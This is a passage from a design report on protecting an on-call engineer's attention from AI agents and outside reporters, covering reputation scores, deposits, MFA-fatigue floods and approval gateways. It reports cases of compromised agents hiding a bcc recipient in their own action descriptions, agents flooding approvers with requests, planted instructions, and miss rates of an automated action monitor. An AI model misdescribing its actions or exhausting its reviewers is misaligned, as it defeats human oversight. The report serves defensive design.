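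The simulations only loosely resemble paging. The agents accused each other, nobody's sleep or attention was at stake, and a language model decided who had really broken the rules. Still, the central finding probably carries over: a series of false reports is strong evidence about a source's reliability, but a single one is not.

The formula needs a change before the firm can use it. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under growing penalties, the score of any agent that makes false reports at a steady rate falls to zero, however low the rate. This is intended for lies, but honest monitors make mistakes too. A monitor that is right 95% of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter. The firm should count only the last year, or the last 100 reports, so that penalties don't keep accumulating.

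The engineer's verdict on each page supplies *v* and *f*. The gate can use the score to set how fast a source's bucket refills. It can also require a check before each page from a source whose score has fallen below, say, one third.

### Bug reports at HackerOne and curl

Software projects have scored and limited strangers' warnings for years. Many receive reports of security flaws through HackerOne, which connects them with outside researchers. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a project can require a minimum "signal", a score based on a researcher's record over the last 365 days. Researchers get three trial reports in total for all the projects whose minimum they don't meet. As soon as a project accepts one of these reports as real, they have three again. If they use all three without success, they have to wait up to 90 days.

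This is a token bucket with *b* = 3 that refills mainly when the sender's reports prove correct. It suits reports from strangers because it hardly affects people who find real flaws but soon limits those who send nonsense. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* credits the company's reputation scores with immediately improving the quality of reports, though the company is judging its own product.

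The system was not enough for curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. Curl began paying for reports of flaws in 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2024). In 2025 people sent in many reports of flaws that an AI had invented, and the confirmed share fell below 5%, by Stenberg's count.

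Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, so one report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. The curl team therefore spent 10 to 80 hours per real flaw when 15% of reports were confirmed, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were.

The rewards gave reporters a reason to exaggerate, because they ran from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg complained in a talk covered by the news site LWN that this was why "every report is labeled critical". Curl had also asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

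Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl security moves again* that reports to curl fell substantially in February. But curl had moved to another reporting platform at the same time, so the end of rewards may not have been the only cause. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April the reports of invented flaws had stopped and the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15–16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

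Stenberg doesn't credit this improvement to removing the reward. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People were still using AI to find flaws, and the AI had become much better at it. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Ending the rewards may have kept some careless reporters away, but curl's figures can't separate that effect from that of the better tools.

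The good reports were a heavier burden than the bad ones. By May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working hours on them. In July the team accepted no reports. After reopening, it received seven in the first week of August, fewer than it had feared, and confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. By October, though, the team was again close to its limit. Since 26 October, reporters have had to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and only flaws of the two highest severity levels go to the security team in private.

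Scoring agents by track record does nothing to prevent this kind of overload. If all 40 of the firm's agents become more accurate and send three times as many valid warnings, their scores rise and the engineer still can't keep up, so the firm would need the shared limit most when its agents are performing best.

A second difficulty is that a source's track record depends on what counts as a correct report. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches free software for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg and the team confirmed five. Another 36 were real bugs without a security risk, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned of. The scanner was therefore right in 41 of 45 cases if any real bug counts, but in only five if the bug must be a vulnerability. The team had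 also become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, which lowers the score of any source that reports after the change.

Yet in September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A gate that had muted the scanner because most of its claims were trivial might have blocked that report. The firm should therefore keep two scores for each source, one for whether its reports are true and one for whether they are as urgent as claimed. A source whose reports are true but often less urgent than claimed should still be allowed to report, but with a lower limit on the urgency it can claim or a check before it pages anyone.

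### Deposits and prices

Some people suggested that curl charge for submitting a report. Stenberg refused because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. But curl ran something like a small test of price in July, when paying customers kept their support while everyone else had to wait. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that no new customers signed up, and concluded that commercial users weren't worried. This is weak evidence about a reporting fee, since a support contract costs much more.

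A deposit is easier on honest senders than a fee because they get it back. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, propose an "attention bond" against spam. The recipient sets a sum that a stranger must deposit to deliver a first message, and keeps it if the message was a waste of time. This shifts the screening to the sender, who knows what is in the message before the recipient does.

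Let *g* be what the sender gains from getting through, *d* the deposit and *q* the chance of losing it. Sending pays if

*g* > *q* × *d*.

With a refundable deposit of $50, a security researcher who is 90% sure of a finding expects to lose $5, while someone with an invented emergency expects to lose nearly all of it. A non-refundable stamp would cost both the same. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne similarly predicted that plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk senders would increase advertising from companies that could afford the fee. Charging deters careless senders much better than determined ones, since neither a stamp nor a deposit stops an intruder who expects to make $10,000 while the engineer is distracted.

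Loder and colleagues argue that deposits can work better than even a perfect filter. Such a filter blocks every message the recipient would rather not read, including some that are worth a lot to the sender, who could have paid the recipient for the trouble. This advantage doesn't carry over to the duty engineer, because fifty dollars may make up for a wasted minute but not for a real emergency that had to wait during that minute.

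There is little evidence on how people behave under such charges. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment with email stamps in which senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, but recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading. *Attention Bonds*, a 2008 post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, objects that deposits would attract payment fraud and that two dollars is a lot of money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal. It adds that deposits require reliable proof of who the sender is, and that anyone with such proof could use reputation instead.

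Inside one firm, most of these problems go away if the deposits are credits instead of money. Suppose each team gets ten credits a month, and each page requires a deposit of two, which the gate returns if the page was real and urgent. If a share *a* of a team's pages meet that test, the team loses 2 × (1 − *a*) credits per page on average, so its credits last for about 5/(1 − *a*) pages. That is five pages if all are false, ten if half are true and 50 if nine in ten are. More accurate teams can therefore send more pages, without a scoring formula. But the person who judges a page should not gain from keeping the deposit, because recipients may misstate their preferences to capture some of the sender's gain, as Loder and colleagues note. A tired engineer might also call a page needless out of irritation, so a colleague should review some of the verdicts.

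*Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue* (Mendelson and Whang, 1990) derives prices for faster service when jobs arrive at random and wait for a single server. Under these prices, users who think only of themselves still send the amount of work and choose the priorities that are best for the whole group. The principle is easiest to see in the earlier example, where ten teams each send an engineer ten messages in one morning, one of them urgent, and each message takes the engineer four minutes.

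Suppose a minute's delay costs one cent for an ordinary message and ten cents for an urgent one. Falsely marking one ordinary message as urgent gets it answered 198 minutes sooner on average, a gain of $1.98. It also delays each of the ten urgent messages by two minutes on average, which costs $2.00, and each of the other 89 ordinary messages by two minutes, which costs $1.78. If the mark costs the full $3.78, nobody will buy it for an ordinary message. Teams will still buy it for an urgent message, where it saves 198 minutes at ten cents each, or $19.80. Each team then does best by marking its messages honestly, so the mark continues to show which messages are urgent.

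The firm should set such prices to cover the delay to others, not to earn money. *Priority Pricing in Queues with a Continuous Distribution of Customer Valuations* (2016) works out the prices that bring a service provider the most revenue. That is a sensible aim for a company selling to outside customers, but not for one that charges its own teams.

### What a price means to an AI agent

These models assume that senders want to avoid the cost. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a price affects it only if its instructions or training make it limit spending. Yamin and colleagues found that stating a cost in the prompt had some effect on medical referrals. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents page more sensibly when each page has a price. Training an agent to keep its bill low is also risky, because it could do so by never reporting anything.

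The charge for an interruption therefore has to fall on people. If the firm takes credits from the team that runs an agent, that team has both a reason and the ability to improve the agent's instructions or repair a faulty monitor. Some teams face more emergencies than others through no fault of their own, so the team that runs the payment system should get more credits than the team that writes product descriptions.

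Charging the team also lets outsiders use up its credits. A stranger could email the server agent and persuade it to interrupt someone, and after a few such emails the server team would have no credits left for a real problem. Lim (2008) warned in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers may make attention bonds unworkable for a similar reason. A spammer who sends messages from somebody else's computer could leave its owner to pay.

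The firm can't bill the stranger. Its best protection is the minimum rule, which keeps the email in the Digest, where it doesn't interrupt anyone. Deposits suit only sources the firm can identify and hold responsible, which in practice means its own staff and teams.

### Shed records and saved-up trust

A source with a bad record can start again under a new name. The curl project tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but a banned person could open another account the next day. Under the scoring formula, a source benefits from a new identity after a single false report, because its score rises from 0.33 back to 0.67.

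HackerOne's remedy is to make identities harder to replace by requiring researchers to verify theirs before they can report to programmes that pay. This reduces privacy somewhat and keeps out people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting on an employer.

For agents, the firm should attach the record to the team and the job, and have the gate refuse pages from unregistered agents. Deleting the server agent and starting a copy then doesn't clear the record. But mistakes made before an agent was repaired still count against it. A new model running under the same name can also behave quite differently from the old one, so the existing record, good or bad, can be misleading. After such a change, the gate could require a check before each of the agent's first few pages and keep the old record until new results replace it.

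A source can also build up a good record and then use it to send a false report. The growing penalties discourage a long run of false reports, but an attacker may need only one. After six accurate reports, a source can send a false one and still have a score of 2/3. In Ye and Steinhardt's proof, the liar's best plan is to send all the accurate reports first. Accurate reports may also be easy to produce, because an agent that can fill a disk can then correctly report that the disk is full.

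A good record should earn a source more pages at its existing urgency ceiling but never raise the ceiling, so that a hundred correct warnings about disks don't let an agent wake someone about a database. Reports should count toward this record only if the source could not have caused the problem itself, and in proportion to what was at stake. HackerOne, for example, weights reputation points by how critical each flaw was, so a string of trivial finds is worth less.

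The checks delay warnings from honest sources. An agent that has been right for three years still needs a check before it can page someone, and a real emergency waits while the check runs. But the firm would want some of these checks anyway, because an intruder could take over a monitor with a perfect record.

### Silenced sources and newcomers

Penalties for false pages can also frighten honest sources into saying nothing. Suppose a source gains *G* when its page proves right and loses *F* when it proves wrong. It does best to page only if the probability *p* that its report is true satisfies

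*p* > *F* / (*F* + *G*).

The firm wants a page whenever *p* × *D* > *c*. If delay would do 20 times as much harm as the interruption, it wants one whenever *p* is above 5%. For the source to want the same, a correct page has to raise its score by at least 19 times as much as a false one lowers it. Under the growing penalties, however, the first false report cancels six accurate ones, so a source protecting its score would stay silent unless it was at least 86% sure. That is far too strict for a technician who smells smoke, though it may be right for accusations, where a mistake harms somebody innocent.

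An unsure source should be able to ask for a check instead of a page, with no effect on its record whatever the result. This is better than rewarding correct pages 19 times as heavily, which would bring back the incentive that curl's bounties created. The source then risks its score only if it pages without a check. Reporting to the Queue or the Digest should never affect its record either. The firm will have to build and maintain more checks, and when an unsure source is right, the page will be delayed by a few minutes. For staff, the firm should also separate honest mistakes from careless ones by asking what the person could see at the time. That takes a manager's time, and some careless people will get away with it.

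Newcomers have no record to judge. The Node.js project, which makes widely used software for running web services, received over 30 reports in a month around the end of 2025, more than its security team could handle. It responded by requiring a HackerOne signal of at least 1.0. On 19 February 2026 it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from new researchers without a signal, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They can still contact the team through a chat service, but somebody who finds one serious flaw may not bother to do so. Loder and colleagues cite research on why newcomers tend to be treated this way: where new identities are easy to create, an open community that doesn't charge for access has to make newcomers "pay their dues", or anyone with a bad record would return as a newcomer.

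HackerOne's three trial reports are one form of such dues. They give an unknown researcher a real chance, but every new identity gets three, so someone with 100 identities gets 300 trial reports.

The firm can instead have all newcomers share one bucket, for instance with a single page per shift, and require a check before each page. A hundred new identities then get no more pages than one would. The drawback is that a troublemaker whose claim passes the check can use up the shared page before an honest newcomer needs it. If the newcomer's emergency passes enough checks to count as verified, the gate sends it anyway. Otherwise it waits in the Queue or the Digest, and the firm has to accept that some real emergencies reported by newcomers will be seen too late.

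## Protecting the overseer from flooding and misleading requests

A request that stays within its source's quota can still lead the engineer to a wrong decision. Someone who wants to distract the engineer or get a harmful action approved can send so many requests that the engineer stops judging them properly, get a harmful action described as harmless, or make the engineer feel that there is no time to check. These tactics are often used together, but each needs its own defence.

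### Repeated login prompts

The best evidence on the volume of requests comes from login approvals on phones. Many companies require an account's owner to approve a login on their phone after somebody enters the password. Anyone who has stolen the password can trigger that request repeatedly. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that the owner may eventually approve a request by accident, to stop the notifications, or because it seems genuine.

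According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in that September, and the contractor eventually accepted one of the login requests. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and downloaded internal messages. The repeated requests alone might not have worked, since Dark Reading reports that the attacker had also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as technical support, and told them to accept.

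Microsoft counted about 6,000 such attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers 15,000 attacks from the following year, in which users accepted only 5% of the fraudulent requests. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 or more. Many requests arrived at the start of the American working day, when people expect to log in.

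Microsoft found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try (Weinert, 2022, *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*). With enough tries, an attacker will probably get even an engineer who never tires to approve a harmful request. Fatigue of the kind Turan simulated makes this more likely.

The main remedy is *number matching*. The login screen shows a two-digit number, and the owner must type it into the phone to approve. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so an attacker gains nothing by sending more requests. Weinert reports that number matching "eliminated" these attacks in live customer environments when the request also showed the app and the location of the login. Weinert worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, and gives no figures. Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for all its push notifications, according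 to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

Number matching is less effective against pressure, because an attacker who is already talking to the victim, as the Uber attacker was, could tell them the number to enter. CISA calls the method an interim measure for organisations that can't yet use phishing-resistant logins.

Number matching also doesn't transfer directly to AI agents, because the engineer didn't start the agent's action and has no second screen to copy from. The invented firm could make the engineer type the name of the affected database before approving. That would force a moment's attention, but every request contains the name, so a flood could still succeed. The firm can come closer to number matching for work that the engineer starts. For example, the gate could accept requests to delete payment data only while the engineer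 has a database move open, and refuse them at all other times without showing them to anyone.

A refusal is also useful information. CISA advises companies to investigate refused logins, since someone else may have the password. Weinert describes a system that responds to repeated requests by having the password changed, which stops the requests at their source. When the firm's engineer refuses a dangerous request, the gate should likewise look up what the agent had read, because the same text may be misleading other agents.

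### Whether urgent wording works

Pressure is harder to measure. Researchers have mostly studied it in phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password, and their results conflict.

*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) reports that urgent wording and appeals to authority both make people more susceptible to phishing. Susceptibility was 69.3% for emails that appealed to authority and 62.9% for those that did not. But the researchers used Levene's test, which compares the spread of results rather than their averages, so the test doesn't establish that the wording made the difference.

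Two workplace experiments also found that persuasion cues had effects, but they ranked the cues differently. De Bona and Paci found employees more vulnerable to urgency than to authority, according to *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024). *Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing* reports a simulated attack on 56,000 people at a multinational financial company, in which the most effective emails used social proof, the suggestion that others had already complied. Authority came next, followed by scarcity, which includes limited time.

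In other studies, urgency had no effect or backfired. In *Creative Persuasion*, participants wrote phishing emails themselves, and deadlines did not predict whether an email succeeded, though an authoritative tone was among the strategies that did best. The review *SoK* (2022) reports that Lawson and colleagues found people more likely to classify an email as phishing when it combined authority and scarcity. The 2024 survey describes the same pattern for legitimate emails. The duty engineer might therefore dismiss a real emergency because a frightened colleague reported it in capital letters.

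The conflict may arise partly because people read the same words differently. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers judge phishing emails that an AI had written for them. When explaining their ratings, participants mentioned urgency 82 times, 43 times as a reason to believe the email and 39 times as a reason to doubt it. One wrote that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another became suspicious of any pressure.

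How well an email fitted the reader's work mattered more. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails when the AI knew only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it also knew their job, their duties, and a colleague and project. Wrong details made them less willing to open it, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to someone who never writes any. Participants almost always became suspicious when a message came through an unexpected channel. They knew that every email was fake and only said what they would do, so the percentages don't predict real clicks.

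For AI agents, this finding is more worrying than anything about urgent wording. A stranger who writes to the firm doesn't know what its databases are called or who is moving them this week, but the server agent has this information. When it passes on the stranger's claim, it will probably add those details and send the message through the channel that the engineer trusts. The agent thus supplies the features that made Francia's emails convincing, without intending to deceive anyone.

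It is safer for the firm to keep the sender's wording from affecting how a message looks and sounds than to train its engineers to distrust urgency. Engineers trained that way would also distrust real emergencies.

### When an agent describes its own action

The third way to misuse attention is to present false content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries and rely on people's tendency to trust a machine's output. An agent's description of what it is about to do is one such summary.

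In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined how ten runtimes, the software in which developers run agents, ask for approval. None of the seven runtimes where they could measure flooding limited the number of requests within a run, and five let an agent raise 20 requests in a single turn. They also tested whether the approved action was the one that ran. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure this, the action could be changed after approval.

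They then built a defence, a gateway that resembles the firm's gate and runs on a separate machine the agent can't reach. When an agent wants to take an action that needs approval, the gateway stores the exact action and writes the request, or card, from it. The user approves on a phone, and the gateway runs the stored action, even if the agent later sends something different. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

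In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which had been compromised, added a hidden copy to another address and left it out of its description of the action. Fifteen AI models from nine vendors acted as approvers. All of them accepted the action when they saw only this description, and all refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients in its title.

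Over 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, these were the results:

| What the 15 models saw | Attacks refused | Range between models | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 13–52% | 0% |
| The card | 98% | 90–100% | 16% |

The last column shows the main drawback, which is that models refused some harmless requests. One model refused 39% of them when it saw the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text such as "report placeholder" in place of real documents, and the models objected when they saw this text on the card. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. But a firm can make the same mistake by showing its engineer technical details that look wrong but are correct.

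The card also helps only if the approver reads it. In a larger test with 609 pairs of office tasks and attacks, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while attempting something else. A simulated approver that compared the request with the task let 54% of attacks through with the agent's description and 3% with the card. Another simulated approver, which believed the agent's text whenever it was visible, still let 54% through with the card. Removing the agent's explanation reduced this to 5%. The 15 AI models, by contrast, did about as well with the explanation as without it.

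None of these experiments involved human subjects. The approvers were either AI models or programs with assumed error rates, and Kodathala and colleagues warn that their results don't show how often people catch attacks. A tired engineer might read the card carefully or skip to the agent's friendly explanation.

### Why limits stop only some floods

Kodathala and colleagues also tested limits on flooding. Their gateway allowed one pending request per session and three per user, merged identical repeats, accepted at most six calls a minute, and locked an agent out after three refusals. Without these limits, an agent that could send up to 30 harmful requests always got one approved by the simulated approver. With the limits, the agent still succeeded in 45–60% of trials.

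A short calculation explains why so many attacks remain. If an approver misses a share *m* of harmful requests and the attacker gets *n* tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

assuming that the tries are independent.

| Share of harmful requests missed (*m*) | Attack succeeds within 3 tries | Attack succeeds within 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 45% |
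| 20% | 49% | Nearly 100% |
| 83% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

The simulated approver missed some differences 20% of the time, and the middle row comes close to the measured results. The bottom row uses the early-session miss rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers. A lockout is almost useless for such a reviewer, who will probably approve the first harmful request and so never reach three refusals. Limits work best for an approver who already judges well, so the firm should improve the request before relying on limits.

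Referring fewer actions to the overseer has limits too. In another simulation with assumed fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway referred every action and in 31% when it referred only those involving payments or new recipients. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the second policy involved actions that the gateway no longer referred.

### What the engineer should see

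The firm can turn this evidence into a standard request. Suppose the server agent asks to delete old orders during the database move, after reading a ticket based on a customer's email:

| Line | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete 48,210 orders from the live payment database | Gate, from the stored command |
| Undo | Not possible for orders placed since the last backup, six hours ago | Gate |
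| If nobody answers | The agent stays idle and no data changes | Gate |
| Source | Server agent, after reading outside content, ceiling Digest | Gate, from its records |
| Why it is in the Queue | The gate's own notice that an agent has stopped | Gate |
| Explanation (not verified) | "Routine cleanup, needed urgently before the move" | Agent |

The first line gives the command's effect rather than the command itself, because a command often doesn't show what approval would do, as Zhong and colleagues found. The gate can count the orders that match the command's search condition without deleting anything. If it can't work out the effect, the request should state this plainly, and the engineer should treat it as a reason to refuse.

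The agent's explanation comes last and stays collapsed until the engineer opens it. Leaving it out would be safer for an engineer who tends to believe the agent, but the agent may have a good reason that the facts don't show. The gate should display the agent's text in plain type, without colours, links, symbols or invisible characters, and shorten it if it is long. Otherwise the agent could imitate the gate's own lines or push them off the screen.

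The source line should use the gate's labels to name both the original source and the last agent. It should also show the ceiling, so that the engineer can see at once that urgent wording in the explanation did not raise the message's priority. For a promoted message, the line should also list the checks that supported it.

Sound and colour should depend only on the level that the gate assigned. Every Page uses the same sound, which nothing else uses, and a message in the Queue is silent even if it contains the word "critical". This protects the engineer from being interrupted by exaggerated messages and from missing a real emergency because the report was calmly worded.

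An "approve similar requests" button would save time, but it would also make each decision matter more. In Kodathala's simulation of an agent that tried to reuse an approval for a new recipient, the button cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with an attentive approver, because the permission excluded new recipients. With a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%. The firm should offer the button only for actions that people can reverse, and each permission should expire at the end of the shift.

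The gate can provide trusted facts about an action only because software can read the command for that action. A report that an intruder is deleting data has no such command behind it. The gate can show where the claim came from and what its own checks found, but it must mark the rest as unverified. Even when a request is accurate, an engineer may approve a harmful action that they understand and consider a good idea.

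### Lockouts that silence an honest source

A lockout after three refusals would catch some honest agents, because engineers often refuse a plan only because they dislike it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. If the firm's engineers did the same, independently each time, the chance that an agent's first three plans were all refused would be 0.39<sup>3</sup>, or about 6%. Two or three of 40 honest agents would be locked out.

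The engineer should have two ways to refuse. "Do it differently" sends the plan back, and only "this should not have been asked" counts towards a lockout. Choosing between them takes a moment's thought, and a tired engineer may press the wrong button, so a colleague should review the lockouts each day.

A stranger could also provoke a lockout on purpose. If outside text leads the server agent to ask for three things that the engineer refuses, the agent can no longer ask for help, perhaps just before a disk fails. To limit the damage, a lockout should only stop the agent from requesting approval for the kind of action that was refused. The agent can still report to the Queue, subject to its current label, and ask for a check. Independent monitors aren't affected, because they reach the gate by another route.

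The gate should also put one notice of the lockout in the Queue, with the three refused requests and what the agent had read before making them. An engineer can then lift the lockout or stop the agent. Without the notice, a locked-out agent looks the same as one with nothing to report.

Limits on pending requests can shut out honest sources in the same way. A limit of three per person may suit someone with one or two agents, but if the firm's engineer had the same limit for 40 agents, a few misled agents could fill it and the others would have to wait. The firm should allow each agent one pending request and avoid a small overall limit on the Queue, because requests waiting there interrupt nobody.

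### Putting an automated reader first

An automated check screens each request before the engineer sees it and settles most of them. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and the one in Claude Code stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. But it can also be fooled, so its design matters as much as the request's.

Anthropic's check on an agent's actions receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's arguments or the text its tools returned, so neither the agent nor a web page it has read can argue for approval. Without this information, the check sometimes lacks context. If an agent tries to cancel a specific job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or guessed.

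A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews those flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

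Later tests were more favourable. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with made-up cases, and after improvements the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded while the check was on. But even without the check, only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance.

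The check may do much worse when a user's instructions are vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous server tasks, in which the system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%). This is weak evidence, because BestHub is summarising someone else's work and an AI model did most of the grading. Some actions never reached the check, because Claude Code allows certain edits without it. Still, the result fits Anthropic's own account of where the check goes wrong. A duty engineer at three in the morning may well give vague instructions.

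A first reader therefore eases the demand on the engineer's attention, but how well it screens requests depends partly on what it reads. Kodathala's 15 models judged requests poorly when they read the agent's description and well when they read the card. They also tended to make the same mistakes, as when all 15 accepted the hidden copy. If the firm uses the same reader for all 40 agents, a misleading request that gets past it from one agent will probably get past it from any of them, whereas three engineers on three shifts might make different mistakes.

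Persistent attackers are still a problem too. At a miss rate of 7%, an attacker with three independent tries would succeed about 20% of the time, and one with ten about 52%. Claude Code limits this by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks. That brings in a person when something is clearly wrong, but a persistent attacker may then face a human reviewer, who catches less than the automated check. When no person is available, Anthropic's system ends the session instead. The firm should do something similar by pausing the agent and sending the engineer a single notice that lists the blocked actions. The engineer then only has to decide whether the agent should continue.

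The reader should be able to refuse a request or pass it on, but never to raise its urgency level, since that would let a persuasive text get a Page. It should choose its verdict from a fixed list and add no summary, which would be one more description for the engineer to trust. For irreversible changes to live systems, the firm can require both the reader's approval and the engineer's. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, the engineer's approval would add almost nothing. Engineers who know the system and see a card written by the gate may do better, but nobody has yet tested this with people.

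## Testing the system and watching it in use

The invented firm can run tests on its own engineers, but it also has to check whether the gate sends them the right messages. If the pager is quiet, the gate may be filtering well, or a real emergency may be sitting unread in the daily summary.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Useful Pages, by source | Pages from the source that needed action at once ÷ all Pages from the source |
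| Level share | Messages at one level ÷ all messages |
| Response time | Time when the engineer read the Page − time when the gate received the message |
| Miss rate | Real emergencies held below Page ÷ all real emergencies |

The engineers' verdicts, which the gate already uses to score sources, show which Pages needed action at once.

The firm should calculate the level share twice, once for the level that the gate works out from the form and once for the level it finally assigns. Inflated urgency does not show in the second figure when a ceiling applies. If the agents began describing half their reports as emergencies, their ceiling would hold those reports in the Queue, and the share of Pages would stay the same.

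The firm should track the slowest tenth of response times as well as the median, and count an unanswered Page as slower than every answered one. If it left unanswered Pages out, its figures would improve whenever an engineer slept through one.

The share of useful Pages means little without the miss rate, because adding checks tends to raise both.

### Telling inflation, fatigue and a low ceiling apart

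These invented figures show how each problem would look in a month's records:

| | Normal month | Priority inflation | Fatigue | Ceiling too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 200 | 340 | 200 | 200 |
| Useful Pages | 60% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Engineers read 90% of Pages within | 5 min | 5 min | 20 min | 5 min |
| Test pages judged correctly | 90% | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Emergencies that auditors find at lower levels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8, seven from one agent |

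In the second column, useful Pages have stayed at about 120 while the total has grown, so the extra Pages are inflation. The firm could easily overlook this, because 340 Pages in 90 shifts is still within the budget of four per shift.

In the fatigue column, the Pages are as good as before but the engineers handle them worse. Engineers who have slowed down for all sources, especially late in the shift, are probably tired, while those who have slowed down for only one monitor have probably stopped trusting its Pages.

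If emergencies from one source are repeatedly found at lower urgency levels, that source's ceiling may be too low. Before raising the ceiling, the firm should see whether a new check could promote such reports.

Inflation can turn into fatigue within weeks, so real records will be less tidy than this table. They will also be noisy. If a monitor sends ten Pages in a month and six are useful, its true share of useful Pages could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the firm should judge a single source on several months of Pages.

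### Looking for emergencies that nobody saw

The firm can count false Pages easily, because each one annoys somebody. To find missed emergencies, someone has to read messages that the gate left in the Queue, the Digest or the Record and decide whether any should have been a Page.

Suppose the gate keeps 10,000 messages a month below Page, and an auditor reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing urgent. If a share *r* of all the messages were urgent, the chance of finding none in *n* would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

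*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

For *n* = 300 that is 1%, so even if the sample contains no missed emergencies, there could still be about 100 a month. To lower this limit to ten, the auditor would have to read about 2,600 messages, which would take 87 hours at two minutes each.

The firm can find more misses by looking where they are most likely. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 messages described harm serious enough for a Page, but a ceiling made the gate hold them back. The other 9,000 contained no urgent claim. Suppose also that a broken check makes the gate miss 20 emergencies a month, 15 of them among the 1,000.

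| Messages read | Missed emergencies found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 0.6 | 46% |
| 200 held-back claims and 100 others | 3.1 | 97% |

To estimate the total, the auditor scales up each group separately:

missed emergencies ≈ 1,000 × *k*<sub>1</sub>/200 + 9,000 × *k*<sub>2</sub>/100,

where *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of urgent messages found in the two samples. Three among the held-back claims and none among the others give an estimate of 15.

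This method gives a weaker guarantee about the other 9,000 messages. After one month, if a sample of 100 contains no missed emergencies, there could still be up to about 270 among the 9,000, more than the random sample allowed for in total. After a year of such samples, the limit falls to about 22 a month, provided that the rate has stayed the same. The auditor should therefore never drop the second group, because it is the only protection against a wrong guess about where the misses are.

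After every outage, loss or serious complaint, someone at the firm should also search the stored messages for an earlier warning. This takes little time when there are few incidents, but it can't uncover harm that nobody has noticed yet.

### Fewer alarms in hospitals, and the missing evidence on harm

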